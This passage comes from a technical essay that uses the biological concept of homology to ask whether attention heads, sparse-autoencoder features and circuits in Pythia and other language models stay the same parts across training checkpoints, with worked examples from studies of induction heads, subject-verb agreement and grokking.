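If the researcher chooses a head afresh at each checkpoint, the score never falls below 0.6, and the mechanism seems to have existed from the start. If the researcher instead traces head B back from the last checkpoint, the mechanism seems to arise after checkpoint 1, and the researcher never examines head A.

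Choosing the highest scorer afresh each time is suitable for dating an ability. For homology, a fixed slot is the better starting point, because choosing afresh assumes that whatever passes the test is the same part, which is what the researcher is trying to establish. However, working backwards from the final model finds only parts that survived. Dahiya and Blondin would not have discovered the early copying heads by tracing the suppressor head, so they looked for them separately at the low point, using prompts they kept out of the later tests.

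Muşat (2024), in *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers*, also worked backwards from a finished circuit. He trained a small transformer, with 24 layers of one head each, to follow chains of paired symbols in which A leads to B, B to C, and so on. He worked out the final circuit by hand and measured the attention along each of its paths at checkpoints saved every 80 steps. After about 3,600 steps of slow learning, an induction head that retrieves B formed abruptly, using layers 14 and 21. A head in layer 22 soon built on it to retrieve C, and heads in layers 23 and 24 later extended the chain. The measurements clearly show how the surviving parts developed, but the method would miss any head that did the same work earlier in training and then stopped.

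A researcher can run both procedures and compare the results. If the same head is best at every checkpoint, the choice of procedure makes no difference. If the best head changes, one head may have replaced another, and the researcher needs to trace both from the checkpoint where the change occurs.

### Following features from checkpoint to checkpoint

Features have no slot to follow, so a researcher first has to find them at each checkpoint. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few directions from a long list. In a common version it computes

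f(x) = ReLU(W_enc x + b) and x̂ = W_dec f(x) + c,

where x is the activation, x̂ is its reconstruction, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of f(x) measures how strongly one feature is active, and the corresponding column of W_dec is that feature's direction. Training rewards accurate reconstruction while keeping most of the entries at zero. Xu and colleagues point out that even two autoencoders trained on the same activations can learn different features.

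*How a Bilingual LM Becomes Bilingual* (2025) fits a new autoencoder at each of six checkpoints between steps 10 and 988,240. This can show what kinds of feature a model has at each stage, but the features are renumbered each time, so their numbers can't be used to match them across checkpoints. The nearest equivalent to following a fixed slot backwards through training would be to fit one autoencoder to the final checkpoint and use it on all the earlier ones. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) tried this with the part of Pythia 160M that turns its final activations into token scores, and the autoencoder failed on early checkpoints.

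Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, fitted independent autoencoders at seven checkpoints of Pythia 160M and 410M. They recorded each feature's activity at 20,000 token positions and paired features between consecutive checkpoints to maximise the total correlation. A pair counted as the same feature if its correlation was at least 0.5, and a chain of such pairs formed a lineage. This threshold is low enough for the sorites problem to apply, since after two links at 0.5 the first and last features could have a correlation of −0.5.

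Stecher and colleagues concentrated on about 50 lineages in each model that held for at least four of the six checkpoints after step 0. They also compared the early features in these lineages directly with the final ones. The activity patterns already matched well at step 1,000, which removes much of the worry about chains for this group, but the directions at that step were almost unrelated to their final values.

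They also come closest to testing the stricter requirement. Removing all 51 persistent features from the final 160M model raised its loss by 0.90, compared with 0.57 for a similar number of less persistent features, although the margins of error overlap. In the 410M model the increases were 0.52 and 0.14, a clear difference. The increase from removing the persistent features grew over the 160M run, apart from a dip around step 120,000. But these tests removed some 50 features together and measured general prediction, so any one feature could lose its effect for a while unnoticed.

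Xu and colleagues instead fit an autoencoder to the first checkpoint, then use it as the starting point for the next, and so on, so each feature keeps its number. For Pythia 410M, the first fit used 300 million tokens, and later ones used 5 or 15 million. The number was an unreliable guide to identity. Some features kept responding to the same token throughout, while others shifted to a different token or a broader concept. One feature first responded to the word "firm" in any sense, then only to "firm" meaning a company. Features' directions also kept rotating after their meanings had settled.

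A crosscoder is an autoencoder trained on several checkpoints at once. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, trained crosscoders on 32 checkpoints of Pythia 160M and 6.9B. For each input they compute one shared list of feature values and then reconstruct every checkpoint's activation from it:

f(x) = σ(Σₜ W_enc⁽ᵗ⁾ a⁽ᵗ⁾(x) + b) and â⁽ᵗ⁾(x) = W_dec⁽ᵗ⁾ f(x) + c⁽ᵗ⁾,

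where a⁽ᵗ⁾(x) is the activation at checkpoint t and σ sets most of the values to zero. Each feature has a separate direction at each checkpoint, and the length of that direction indicates how strongly the feature is present. If the length is close to zero, the feature plays almost no part there.

Ge and colleagues found some features that existed at random initialization and many that began to form around step 1,000. Most of the later ones lasted for over 60% of the checkpoints. Around step 1,000, most features also turned sharply, to directions nearly orthogonal to their earlier ones. Each still counts as the same feature because it keeps the same index in the crosscoder.

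Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, add a causal measure. They trained crosscoders on two or three checkpoints at a time, using 1B versions of Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM, a multilingual model. They then estimated how much setting each feature to zero would harm subject-verb agreement. A feature's relative effect at one checkpoint is

|effect at that checkpoint| / sum of |effects| at all the checkpoints compared.

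A feature that responds to "man" had relative effects of 0.52, 0.01 and 0.46 at three Pythia checkpoints, taken at 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens. Bayazit and colleagues classify it as shared between the first and last checkpoints. It would probably fail the stricter requirement, since its effect at the middle checkpoint is only about a fiftieth of its effect at the other two. Ramsey and Peterson would allow the gap if something directly underlying the effect had persisted. For example, the model might still have represented "man" at 4 billion tokens without using it for agreement. The measure can't show this, and it also ignores the direction of an effect, so a feature that helped at first and later did harm could appear to have been maintained.

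### When the tool creates the continuity

All three ways of linking features across checkpoints can make a history look more continuous than it was. Stecher and colleagues' matching can drift along a chain of checkpoints. An autoencoder that starts from its predecessor tends to stay close to it, and without further training it would show perfect continuity no matter how the network changed.

Xu and colleagues tested for this by starting from the final checkpoint and carrying the autoencoder backwards through training. The overall pattern of feature formation was similar, so it does not depend on the direction of tracking. But each autoencoder still started from the one at the neighbouring checkpoint, and a similar overall pattern doesn't show that the same individual features were linked in both directions of tracking. They call strict tracking of features impractical and present their method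 as a tool for study.

The problem is more serious for crosscoders, which are designed to give a feature the same value on an input at every checkpoint. Suppose a network recognises French at step 10,000 but at step 500 only has slightly unusual activations on French words. The activations from step 10,000 can make the French feature active, and the crosscoder can then give that feature a direction at step 500 that captures the unusual activations. The output would show one French feature that existed early and later changed direction, even though the network may not have had a French feature at step 500.

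Ge and colleagues argue that a crosscoder is unlikely to merge unrelated features, because activating one would also activate the others and make the reconstruction worse. They also consider splitting one feature into several wasteful, though they find occasional splits. They used separate probes to check that the length of a direction reflects the strength of the feature. These are good reasons to think that a crosscoder groups features that respond to the same inputs. But a network could lose one French feature and learn another, and the crosscoder would probably give both the same number because both respond to French, even though a biologist would call them analogues.

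Researchers could estimate how often the tools link similar features that lack common descent by applying the same tools to checkpoints from two different seeds. The number of features linked across the two runs would give a baseline. Links within a single run would count as evidence of continuity only if their number were well above that baseline.

### What the gaps between checkpoints can hide

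Suppose a mechanism disappears for d steps and then returns, and the checkpoints are s steps apart. If the lapse occurs at a random point, the chance that at least one checkpoint falls within it is d/s, or 1 if d is larger than s. The table gives this chance for a 500-step lapse within the widest gap between checkpoints in each set of Pythia checkpoints.

| Checkpoints | Widest gap | Chance of detecting the lapse |
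|---|---|---|
| All public Pythia checkpoints | 1,000 steps | 50% |
| Xu and colleagues, 410M model | 5,000 steps | 10% |
| Ge and colleagues | about 14,000 steps | 4% |
| Stecher and colleagues | 40,000 steps | 1% |
| Bayazit and colleagues, the three checkpoints above | about 141,000 steps | 0.4% |

The same gaps could hide a handover from one head to another and back, or a brief reversal of an effect. Muşat estimates attention between checkpoints by linear interpolation, which is reasonable for checkpoints only 80 steps apart but assumes that nothing unusual happened in between.

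Dahiya and Blondin therefore also used a separately trained 160M model, with checkpoints every 50 steps around the dip. Its low point came at step 2,850, rather than at step 2,000 as in the public model. The extra checkpoints show how such a dip unfolds, but they come from a different run, so they cannot be the public model's missing intermediates. Filling that gap would require repeating the original training from the last checkpoint before it, with the same data and optimiser state.

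### Abrupt change and induction heads

Induction heads form abruptly, but a course page by the Bau Lab, a research group that studies the internal workings of neural networks, describes intermediate stages. It places previous-token heads at about 1.5 billion tokens, induction heads at 2 billion and the connection between them at 2.2 billion, with the full circuit working by 2.5 billion. The page is a secondary source, and it gives the width of the transition as about 50 million tokens in one place and about 500 million in another. In Pythia, those widths would correspond to roughly 24 and 240 steps, and either could fit entirely between two public checkpoints.

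A change can look like a jump even if every step is small. Take the suppressor head in Pythia 160M, and suppose that its prompt has 14 tokens and that the 13 other tokens all have an attention score of 0. If the second mention of the repeated name has score s, its share of attention is

share = eˢ / (eˢ + 13).

A share of 0.0088 corresponds to a score of about −2.2, and a share of 0.849 to about 4.3. If the score rose evenly over the 1,000 steps, it would rise by about 0.0065 per step, and the share would never change by more than 0.0016 in one step. The share would be 0.18 at step 2,500 and 0.53 at step 2,750. The recorded values are therefore compatible with smooth change, but they don't prove it.

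How abrupt a change looks also depends on what researchers measure. Xu and colleagues measured how similar activations become on the inputs that each feature ends up responding to, and found that most features formed gradually. Ge and colleagues found both gradual and abrupt cases. In Pythia 6.9B, they found that features responding to the previous token emerged at about steps 1,000 to 5,000, but most induction features emerged at steps 10,000 to 100,000, long after induction heads normally form. In grokking, accuracy on unseen examples jumps late in training, but the responsible circuit can grow for a long time before the jump.

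An abrupt change is therefore not enough by itself to rule out continuity. If nothing earlier did the induction head's job, a steep rise marks the head's origin. The question of a break arises only if someone claims that an earlier mechanism turned into the later one, and finer sampling may then settle it. Suppose both mechanisms use the same head. If checkpoints every few steps show the head's effect falling to zero before rising again, there is a break under the stricter requirement, even if the weights changed smoothly. If the effect stays above the threshold throughout, the apparent jump resulted from widely spaced checkpoints.

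Sampling can be no finer than one checkpoint per training step. A single update is normally too small for this to matter, but the bound on activation change holds only if the gradient stays within limits. In a run with loss spikes, such as the two outliers among the 410M PolyPythias runs, one update might be large enough to damage a mechanism, and there would be no intermediate form to save.

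## When the parts change and the behaviour stays

A network can keep an ability for most of a training run while the attention heads behind it change. The criteria of position, special quality and continuity may then give different answers for the heads and the circuit they belong to. Biologists have met a similar difficulty in embryos, where the same organ can develop in different ways.

### Homology at several levels

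Anatomists regard the gut as homologous in all vertebrates, but the embryologist Gavin de Beer pointed out that it develops from different parts of the embryo in different groups. In sharks it grows from the roof of the embryonic gut cavity, in lampreys from the floor, and in frogs from both. In birds and reptiles it grows from the lower layer of a disc of cells on top of the yolk.

In 1991 the neurobiologists Georg Striedter and Glenn Northcutt proposed a hierarchical view of homology that allows for such cases. In their view, biologists have to establish homology separately for genes, developmental processes, anatomical structures and behaviours. Homologous organs can develop by non-homologous processes, as the gut does. Homologous genes can also be involved in building non-homologous organs, as PAX6 is in the eyes of insects and vertebrates.

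Developmental system drift is a change in the process that produces a trait while the trait itself stays the same. The usual example is the vulva, the opening through which nematode worms lay eggs. In *Caenorhabditis elegans*, the cells that form it respond mainly to a signal from the EGF family of proteins. In *Pristionchus pacificus*, a distant relative, the corresponding cells respond to signals from the Wnt family.

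A simple model shows why something similar can happen in training. Suppose two heads add a and b to the score of the correct verb, and the loss is

L = (a + b − 3.5)².

The loss is zero at (3.5, 0), (2, 1.5) and (0, 3.5), so training can shift the entire contribution from the first head to the second without raising the loss. In the earlier example, the network got worse halfway through the exchange of two neurons, but here it does not, because each head keeps its own weights and only the heads' total contribution matters. This is only a sketch, since real heads also affect each other through the layers between them, but it explains why such a change may not show up in the loss or the behaviour.

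### The algorithm for indirect object identification

*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) was the first large study of how circuits in language models change during training. The researchers tracked the circuits for four simple tasks over 300 billion training tokens in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. At each checkpoint, a program estimated the importance of every connection and searched for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance.

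They examined the algorithm itself for one task, indirect object identification. In the example with John and Mary, where the correct answer is "Mary", the final circuit worked in three stages:

1. Induction heads and, in most of the models, duplicate-token heads (which attend to an earlier copy of the current token) provide the information that "John" occurs twice.
2. S-inhibition heads use this information to turn the next group of heads away from "John".
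3. Name-mover heads attend to "Mary" and copy it, while copy-suppression heads lower the score of "John".

To measure whether a model still worked this way at an earlier checkpoint, Tigges and colleagues used path patching, a form of activation patching in which the change to a head reaches only certain later components. They recorded how each change affected the preference for "Mary" and, for each stage, computed

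share = total effect of the expected kinds of head / total effect of all heads that could act at that point.

If S-inhibition heads accounted for 3 units of effect on the name movers and all earlier heads together accounted for 5, the share would be 60%. The share for name-mover and copy-suppression heads stayed above 70%, and the other two shares were generally above 50%. These results cover models from 160M upwards because the 70M model did not learn the task.

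Individual heads changed a good deal over the same period. In Pythia 160M, head 6 of layer 4 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens (roughly step 1,900) and suddenly stopped being one at about 30 billion (roughly step 14,300). Successor heads raise the score of the next item in a series, such as "Friday" after "Thursday", and contribute to another of the four tasks, giving a later year than the one in the prompt. Late in training, the main successor head, head 9 of layer 5, lost its function just as head 0 of layer 11 gained more of it. Tigges and colleagues suggest that self-repair, in which other components compensate for a loss, may help keep performance steady, but they did not test this.

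Their shares are good evidence that heads of the expected kinds continued to produce most of the behaviour. They are weaker evidence of homology, because the researchers chose the heads afresh at each checkpoint. To count as a name mover, for example, a head had to score above 10% on a copying test, and ablating it had to lower performance. A share could therefore stay at 70% even if different heads had replaced all those that originally contributed to it. The measurements also begin only once all the kinds of head are present, so they leave out the early stage at which, as Dahiya and Blondin found, Pythia models give the wrong name a higher probability than the right one.

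Pythia 160M was an exception to the common pattern, with no duplicate-token heads in its circuit. This did not lower its first-stage score because that score counts induction heads and duplicate-token heads together, although the two kinds find the repeated name by different means.

### Subject-verb agreement in Pythia 1B

Two years later, *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) followed one of the other tasks, subject-verb agreement, in more detail. Its prompts came in pairs, such as "The guard near the doctors", which calls for "is", and "The guards near the doctors", which calls for "are". A model got a pair right only if it gave the correct verb the higher probability in both prompts.

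Their measure of strength is the agreement gap,

G = average of log(p(correct verb) / p(other verb)).

At the end of training, Pythia 1B had a gap of 3.48, so the correct verb was typically about 32 times as likely as the other. To test a component, Yao and colleagues intervened on it in two ways. For necessity, they replaced its activation with an average. For sufficiency, they replaced it with its activation from the other prompt of the pair. If G_b is the gap on the original prompt and G_s is the gap on the other prompt, with "correct" still referring to the original verb, then

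necessity = (G_b − G_ablated) / G_b

sufficiency = (G_b − G_swapped) / (G_b − G_s).

In the final model, G_b is 3.48 and G_s is −3.48. Ablating head 7 of layer 13 (L13 H7) reduces the gap to 1.15, so its necessity is (3.48 − 1.15)/3.48, or 67%. Swapping its activation changes the gap to −1.25, so its sufficiency is (3.48 + 1.25)/6.96, or 68%. One head therefore accounts for about two thirds of the effect by either measure.

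Pythia 1B learned agreement early. Up to step 512 the models always preferred singular verbs, so they got almost no pairs right. By step 2,000 Pythia 1B had 99.0% accuracy and a gap of 3.21. Its final accuracy was lower, at 94.8%, and the remaining errors came from prompts where the second noun differed in number from the subject.

The components changed much more than the behaviour. The table gives the lower of the necessity and sufficiency scores for each of three heads. It also gives the size of the smallest set of top-ranked neurons at the subject that was at least 50% necessary and 50% sufficient.

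| Step | L15 H7 | L15 H2 | L13 H7 | Neurons in the set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 49.4% | 30.7% | under 3.5% | 555 |
| 5,000 | 51.2% | 24.2% | 11.5% | 83 |
| 8,000 | 42.8% | 18.0% | 21.6% | 42 |
| 18,000 | 24.5% | 15.1% | 41.1% | 21 |
| 50,000 | 8.5% | 13.9% | 54.9% | 41 |
| 143,000 | 3.9% | 14.2% | 67.1% | 31 |

Two heads in layer 15 carried most of the information about number at first, but L13 H7 had overtaken both by step 18,000. The shift was gradual, and at step 8,000 all three heads had a considerable effect.

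The neurons were much more stable. Yao and colleagues estimated each neuron's contribution by multiplying its activation by the gradient of the agreement gap, then tested the highest-ranked neurons by intervention. All 21 neurons in the set at step 18,000 were among the 42 at step 8,000. Twenty of them were among the 41 at step 50,000, and 18 were among the final 31. The set sizes are estimates, because the researchers tested sets of 1, 2, 4, 8 neurons and so on and interpolated between them.

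To find out which head each neuron worked through, the researchers swapped the neuron's activation twice, the second time blocking its influence on one head. Any part of the effect that disappeared must have passed through that head. Early in training, the neurons worked mainly through L15 H7. Later, many worked through both L15 H7 and L13 H7, and by the end most worked through L13 H7.

Yao and colleagues also built a small version of the final circuit by hand, using L13 H7 and 18 neurons (not the 18 that persisted from step 18,000). Ten of the neurons act at the subject and respond strongly to plural nouns but hardly at all to singular ones. The other eight act at the position where the model predicts the verb. Three of these promote the correct form and five work against it. The whole circuit was 78% necessary and 83% sufficient, and it also worked on sentences from Wikipedia. Its sufficiency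 fell to 42% when an adverb such as "often" came just before the verb.

### Other runs and another model

The same researchers repeated the analysis on ten runs of Pythia 410M with different seeds. Median accuracy was 96.9% at step 2,000 and 91.7% at the end. Between those two checkpoints, the three most important heads changed in every run, but the leading head changed in only six:

| Change in the leading head | Runs |
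|---|---|
| None | 4 |
| To a head in an earlier layer | 3 |
| To a head in a later layer | 2 |
| To another head in the same layer | 1 |

The move from layer 15 to layer 13 in Pythia 1B is therefore one of several possible outcomes. In one of the four runs without a change, head 15 of layer 20 led throughout while the set of neurons at the subject shrank from 477 to 29, so neurons and heads can reorganise separately.

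In most runs the important neurons persisted, as they did in Pythia 1B. Across checkpoints from step 8,000 onwards, a median of 85% of the neurons in a run's smallest set were also in all its other sets. The exceptions were the two runs with loss spikes that van der Wal and colleagues had identified as outliers. In one, none of the 12 neurons in the set at step 50,000 were among the final 30, although the network's ability at agreement had hardly declined. In the other, the network lost much of that ability and relearned it, and only one of 35 neurons remained.

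In *Time Course MechInterp*, Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) found frequent changes among heads in a different kind of task. They tested OLMo-7B, which has 1,024 heads, on 160 facts, such as the capital of Canada. They examined 40 checkpoints from the first 200,000 steps and the fully trained model. At each one, they traced which components contributed to each predicted token and sorted the components by role. For example, general heads contributed to tokens of all kinds, while answer-specific heads contributed only to the answers for particular facts.

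The number of active heads rose from 113 to 423. General heads were fairly stable, but answer-specific heads changed often. Hakimi and colleagues compared the answer-specific heads at step 200,000 with those in the final model, dividing the number of heads in both sets by the number in at least one. The result was only 0.2. If each set contained 99 heads, they would share 33.

These switches are less informative than the handover in Pythia 1B, because Hakimi and colleagues did not ablate the heads. They also counted a head as switching roles whenever its contribution score crossed 0.1, so a move from 0.09 to 0.11 counted even if the head was doing almost the same thing. Many changes could also have gone unrecorded in the long gap before the final model.

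Hakimi and colleagues also found that the MLP halves of the layers kept their roles better than the heads did. This seems to agree with the stable neurons in Pythia, but an MLP half contains thousands of neurons and will probably look general whatever they do individually. Hakimi and colleagues make this point too, and add that the higher threshold they used for the MLP halves may exaggerate how general these components are. Yao and colleagues followed individual neurons, so their results are better evidence for the contrast.

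### Applying the criteria to Pythia 1B

The neurons at the subject keep the same places in the network, but the criterion of special quality provides better evidence that their function lasted, because the task does not determine which neurons carry the information. Pythia 1B has 131,072 neurons (16 layers of 8,192). Random sets of 21 and 42 neurons would share about 0.007 neurons on average, but all 21 neurons in the actual smaller set were also in the larger one.

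Random choice is a weak baseline, because a network that rebuilt its mechanism might favour the same neurons again. The two outlier runs suggest that this would not happen reliably, since the sets that formed after their disruptions contained none of the 12 earlier neurons in one run and one of 35 in the other. These models were smaller, so the comparison is indirect, but it makes it hard to explain by rebuilding why 18 of 21 neurons persisted in Pythia 1B.

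The evidence for continuity is also fairly good. All but two of the 42 neurons at step 8,000 were in the set at step 5,000, so at least 19 of the 21 were in it too. Continuity before then is less clear, because only 70 of the 83 neurons found at step 5,000 were among the 555 in the set at step 2,000. Set membership is also weaker evidence than ablations, which the stricter continuity requirement calls for.

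The heads give a different result. L15 H7 and L13 H7 are in different layers and have different connections. Layer numbers start at 0, so layer 15 is the last layer of Pythia 1B. Attention and MLP run in parallel within each Pythia layer, so no neuron can use the output of L15 H7, and that head must influence the choice of verb directly. L13 H7 influences it both directly and through neurons in layers 14 and 15. The highest contribution score of any neuron at the verb position rose from 0.01 at step 2,000 to 0.69 at the end of training, which fits the growth of this second route.

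The heads also differ in their inputs. The two heads in layer 15 took the number almost entirely from the subject, whereas L13 H7 increasingly took it from the preposition as well. When Yao and colleagues swapped activations along single connections in the final model, L13 H7 scored 0.380 for its connection to the subject and 0.184 for the one to the preposition. Neither head in layer 15 ever scored above 0.005 for the preposition. A replacement head could have done the same job without this extra connection, so the difference counts against homology.

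No intermediate forms connect the two heads either. Each can be traced in its own slot, and one weakened as the other strengthened. With a 10% threshold for the effect, L15 H7 meets the stricter requirement from step 2,000 to step 18,000 but fails it at step 50,000. L13 H7 meets it from step 5,000 onwards. L15 H2 meets it at every checkpoint in the table, so the early circuit kept one of its heads, in a smaller role. L15 H7 and L13 H7 were active at the same time, so calling them the same part would also require that coexisting heads can be one character, which is a separate question.

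| Part | Position | Special quality | Continuity | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons at the subject | Same slots, but they feed a different head | The same few neurons out of 131,072 | Good from about step 5,000 | Homologous as carriers of the subject's number |
| Leading transport head | Different slot, layer and connections | Only the later head reads the preposition | Two separate histories that overlap | Analogous |
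| Whole circuit | Information still passes from subject to verb | Neurons shared, main route different | No gap in the behaviour, but the route changed | Homologous in its neurons and in L15 H2, but not in its main route |

The last verdict follows the rule that a claim of homology should state the respect in which two things are the same. A simple yes or no would leave out either the change of route or the neurons that lasted. The gut and the nematode vulva are inexact parallels. In both, the organ stays the same and the process that builds it differs, whereas the heads that changed in Pythia 1B are parts of the working circuit itself. In the hierarchical view, the closest match is a homologous behaviour that depends on partly non-homologous structures.

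### What could keep the whole the same

Some biologists and philosophers explain the persistence of a body part by a "character identity mechanism", a closely integrated set of interacting parts with a recognisable causal role. Biologists can trace this mechanism through evolution even when the processes that activate it and the form of the resulting organ have changed. In a cell type, it might be a group of regulatory genes that keep one another active. Damage to the mechanism tends to eliminate the character completely because nothing else does the same job.

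L15 H7 and L13 H7 cannot fill this role in Pythia 1B, since one replaced the other. The persistent neurons at the subject are a better candidate because they can be traced across checkpoints and continued to represent number while the heads that used their output changed.

It is less clear that the persistent neurons are integrated or that nothing else performs the same function. Yao and colleagues chose each set to be just over 50% necessary and sufficient, so other components could account for nearly half of the effect. There is also no evidence that the neurons sustain one another. A researcher could test this by ablating the persistent neurons in the early layers and measuring whether those in later layers still respond to plural nouns. If they did, the set would be a collection of separate detectors, not a mechanism in the biologists' sense.

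These neurons might also fix the identity of the plural representation rather than of agreement, which would be only one of its uses. They act at the subject, before the model has reached the verb, and a representation of plural nouns is probably useful for other purposes, such as choosing between "it" and "they". This account would still give definite answers. In the outlier run that lost all 12 of its neurons, the character would be new even though the behaviour had hardly changed.

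The philosopher Jun Otsuka proposed another definition in 2017. He represents a developmental mechanism as a causal graph, in which an arrow from one variable to another means that changing the first would change the second. Two graphs match if their variables can be paired one to one so that every arrow in one has a counterpart in the other. Under his definition, two parts are homologous if their causal graphs match because of common ancestry.

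This idea suits circuits well, because a circuit is already a causal graph and researchers can test its arrows by intervention. The main routes for agreement in Pythia 1B were

step 2,000: subject neurons → L15 H7 → verb, and subject neurons → L15 H2 → verb

step 143,000: subject neurons → L13 H7 → verb, and L13 H7 → later neurons → verb.

The later graph also has an arrow from the preposition to L13 H7 and a weaker route through L15 H2. The two graphs do not match, since the later one has more variables and an arrow between L13 H7 and the later neurons that has no counterpart at step 2,000. If all the heads and later neurons are combined into one variable, however, both become

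subject's number → transport → verb.

At this level of detail, the graphs match at every checkpoint in the table. Otsuka's definition therefore settles the case only once someone has chosen the variables. A researcher can check whether each proposed arrow exists, so the choice is not arbitrary, but several choices may pass that check.

The condition about ancestry is needed because the simplified graph would also fit the ten runs of Pythia 410M, whose heads have no common ancestor. Without it, agreement circuits from different seeds would be homologous merely because they all move information from the subject to the verb. Within a single run, a researcher would have to show that the graph itself persisted, not only the slots. For Pythia 1B, this means showing that the heads' work overlapped and that the change from one head to the next left no gap.

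### Whether "same algorithm" is a claim of homology

Tigges and colleagues conclude that models kept the same overall algorithm while the attention heads implementing it changed. Whether this amounts to homology depends partly on how specific the description of the algorithm is.

According to Yao and colleagues, any circuit for subject-verb agreement must at least recognise and store the subject's number, move that information to the position where the model predicts the verb, and favour the matching verb form. Only attention heads move information between positions in a transformer, and the subject in these prompts comes several words before the verb. Every transformer that solves the task must therefore fit this description. It fits Pythia 1B at steps 2,000 and 143,000, but it would also fit if training had replaced the whole early circuit, so the match has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is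 no evidence of descent.

The algorithm for indirect object identification is more specific. Other mechanisms are possible, since GPT-2 models use a different circuit and Pythia itself copied the repeated name early in training. The high shares that Tigges and colleagues measured could have been low, so they are some evidence of how the models worked at each checkpoint.

Finding the same algorithm at different points in training is weak evidence of descent. The algorithm also appeared, with small differences, in Pythia models of several sizes that Biderman and colleagues had trained separately. Training in this setting evidently tends to produce it, so a match is likely whether or not the mechanism persisted. Tigges and colleagues warn that harder tasks may allow a greater variety of algorithms. A match on such tasks would be less likely by chance and therefore better evidence of persistence.

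Philosophers of biology have had a related dispute about mechanisms. Suzuki and Saigo, in *A Category-theoretic Interpretation of the Homology Concept in Biology*, review the view that homologues form a natural kind, a group whose members share a cluster of properties because similar mechanisms maintain those properties. They report the philosopher Carl Craver's objection that whether two mechanisms count as the same depends partly on our interests. A researcher who wants to know whether a finding about the final model applies at step 20,000 may need to compare only the three stages of the algorithm, but someone who wants to remove an ability by ablating a head needs to know which head is responsible at that step.

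Suzuki and Saigo also point out that nothing fixes in advance how much of a body belongs to one homologue. The same problem affects measurements of overlap between circuits. In Pythia 1B, all 21 neurons that were important at step 18,000 were among the 42 that were important at step 8,000. Yao and colleagues divided by the size of the smaller set, which gives an overlap of 100%. Tigges and colleagues divided the number of shared components by the number that appear in at least one of the circuits, which would give 21/42, or 50%. Both figures describe the same shrinking set, but the first suggests that the neurons persisted and the second that half of them changed.

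Craver's objection still allows some answers to be better than others, because once a researcher has chosen a level of detail, the interventions determine whether two circuits match at that level. But a match shows only that the circuits work in the same way. To claim homology, the researcher must also identify components or connections that lasted, and show that they were present at the checkpoints in between.

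For Pythia 1B, such a claim would give several dates of origin. The network had the ability by step 2,000, and at least 19 of the 21 neurons that mattered at step 18,000 were in use by step 5,000. L13 H7 had a measurable effect by step 5,000 but became the leading head only between steps 8,000 and 18,000. Dating "the agreement circuit" to step 2,000 would be right for the behaviour and for L15 H2, but not for the route that carried most of the information at the end.

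## Coexisting and repeated parts

Two attention heads that do the same job at the same checkpoint can't be one part that has moved. The palaeontologist Colin Patterson used the same reasoning in his 1982 test of conjunction, under which two structures that occur together in one organism are not the same character.

The mammalian jaw joint, for example, has the same function as a lizard's and lies in nearly the same place, but it is a separate part that replaced the older joint, not a modified form of it. We know this because *Morganucodon*, an early relative of mammals that lived about 200 million years ago, had both joints on each side of its head.

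The test can only reject a homology. Bird wings and insect wings never occur in the same animal, but that does not make them homologous. Patterson therefore combined the test with similarity and with congruence, which is agreement with the family tree that other characters support.

### Repeated parts and duplicated genes

Taken literally, the test would also rule out any homology between the vertebrae of one backbone. Biologists make an exception for such repeated parts, whose relation Owen had already named serial homology. The third and fourth vertebrae of a cat's neck are distinct parts, as the test implies, but also instances of one kind of part. The same developmental process forms them from successive segments of the embryo.

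Genes can repeat because a cell accidentally copies one twice. The genes for the alpha and beta chains of haemoglobin, for example, come from a single older gene that duplicated. Biologists call two genes paralogues if their lines separated at a duplication, as those of the human alpha and beta genes did. They call two genes orthologues if their lines separated when one species split into two, as those of the human and frog alpha genes did.

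Paralogues usually occur in the same genome, so the test of conjunction detects them. The test fails if one species later loses one copy and another species loses the other. Each species then has a single gene, and the two genes look like orthologues although they diverged at the duplication.

### Attention heads as repeated parts

The heads of one layer have something in common with both vertebrae and duplicated genes:

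| | Vertebrae of one animal | Duplicated genes | Heads of one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied from one another | No | Yes | No |
| Source of the likeness | Same developmental process | Same ancestral sequence | Same architecture and same loss |
| Starting state | Similar embryonic segments | Identical | Different random weights |

Heads are closer to vertebrae, because ordinary training never copies one head into another. But an embryo's development largely determines what a vertebra will be, whereas the architecture does not determine what a head will compute. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) points out that an induction head is a mechanism that ordinary heads learn, not a special type of head. Two heads in the same layer are therefore serially homologous as architectural slots, but if both become induction heads, that further similarity is homoplasy.

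An experiment in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) supports this comparison. During training, the researchers reinitialised any head whose prefix-matching score rose above 0.3. The model went on to form more induction heads than in an ordinary run. Unlike a duplicated gene, which needs an existing gene as its template, these heads did not need to inherit anything from the erased ones. When the researchers also reset the optimiser state for the reinitialised heads, training got stuck and the prefix-matching score of every head increased.

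Duplicated genes still illustrate a mistake that researchers can make when comparing branched runs. Suppose a checkpoint has two induction heads, A and B, and a researcher fine-tunes two copies of it. Head A in one copy corresponds to head A in the other, much as orthologues do. If one copy then loses A and the other loses B, each has one induction head. The two remaining heads are different parts, even though both descend from induction heads in the same checkpoint. A researcher who looked only for "the induction head" in each model would wrongly match them, but checking their indices would reveal the mistake.

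### Memorising and generalising in one network

The conjunction test adds little for slots, because their indices already distinguish one head from another. It is more useful for mechanisms that share components, as in grokking, where a network first memorizes its training examples and only much later begins to answer unseen ones correctly.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out in detail what happens inside such a network. They trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, so that 100 + 20 gives 7, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon got all the training pairs right, but its accuracy on the remaining pairs stayed low for about the first 10,000 epochs (passes through the training set).

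The finished network turns each number into angles and adds the angles. Its score for a possible answer c is approximately

score(c) = Σₖ αₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113),

where k takes five values, 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, which Nanda and colleagues call the key frequencies, and αₖ is the weight of each. If c is the right answer, every cosine is 1, so with equal weights of 1 the score is 5. If c is off by one, the cosines are about 0.71, −0.37, −0.65, −0.69 and −0.97, and the score is about −2.0.

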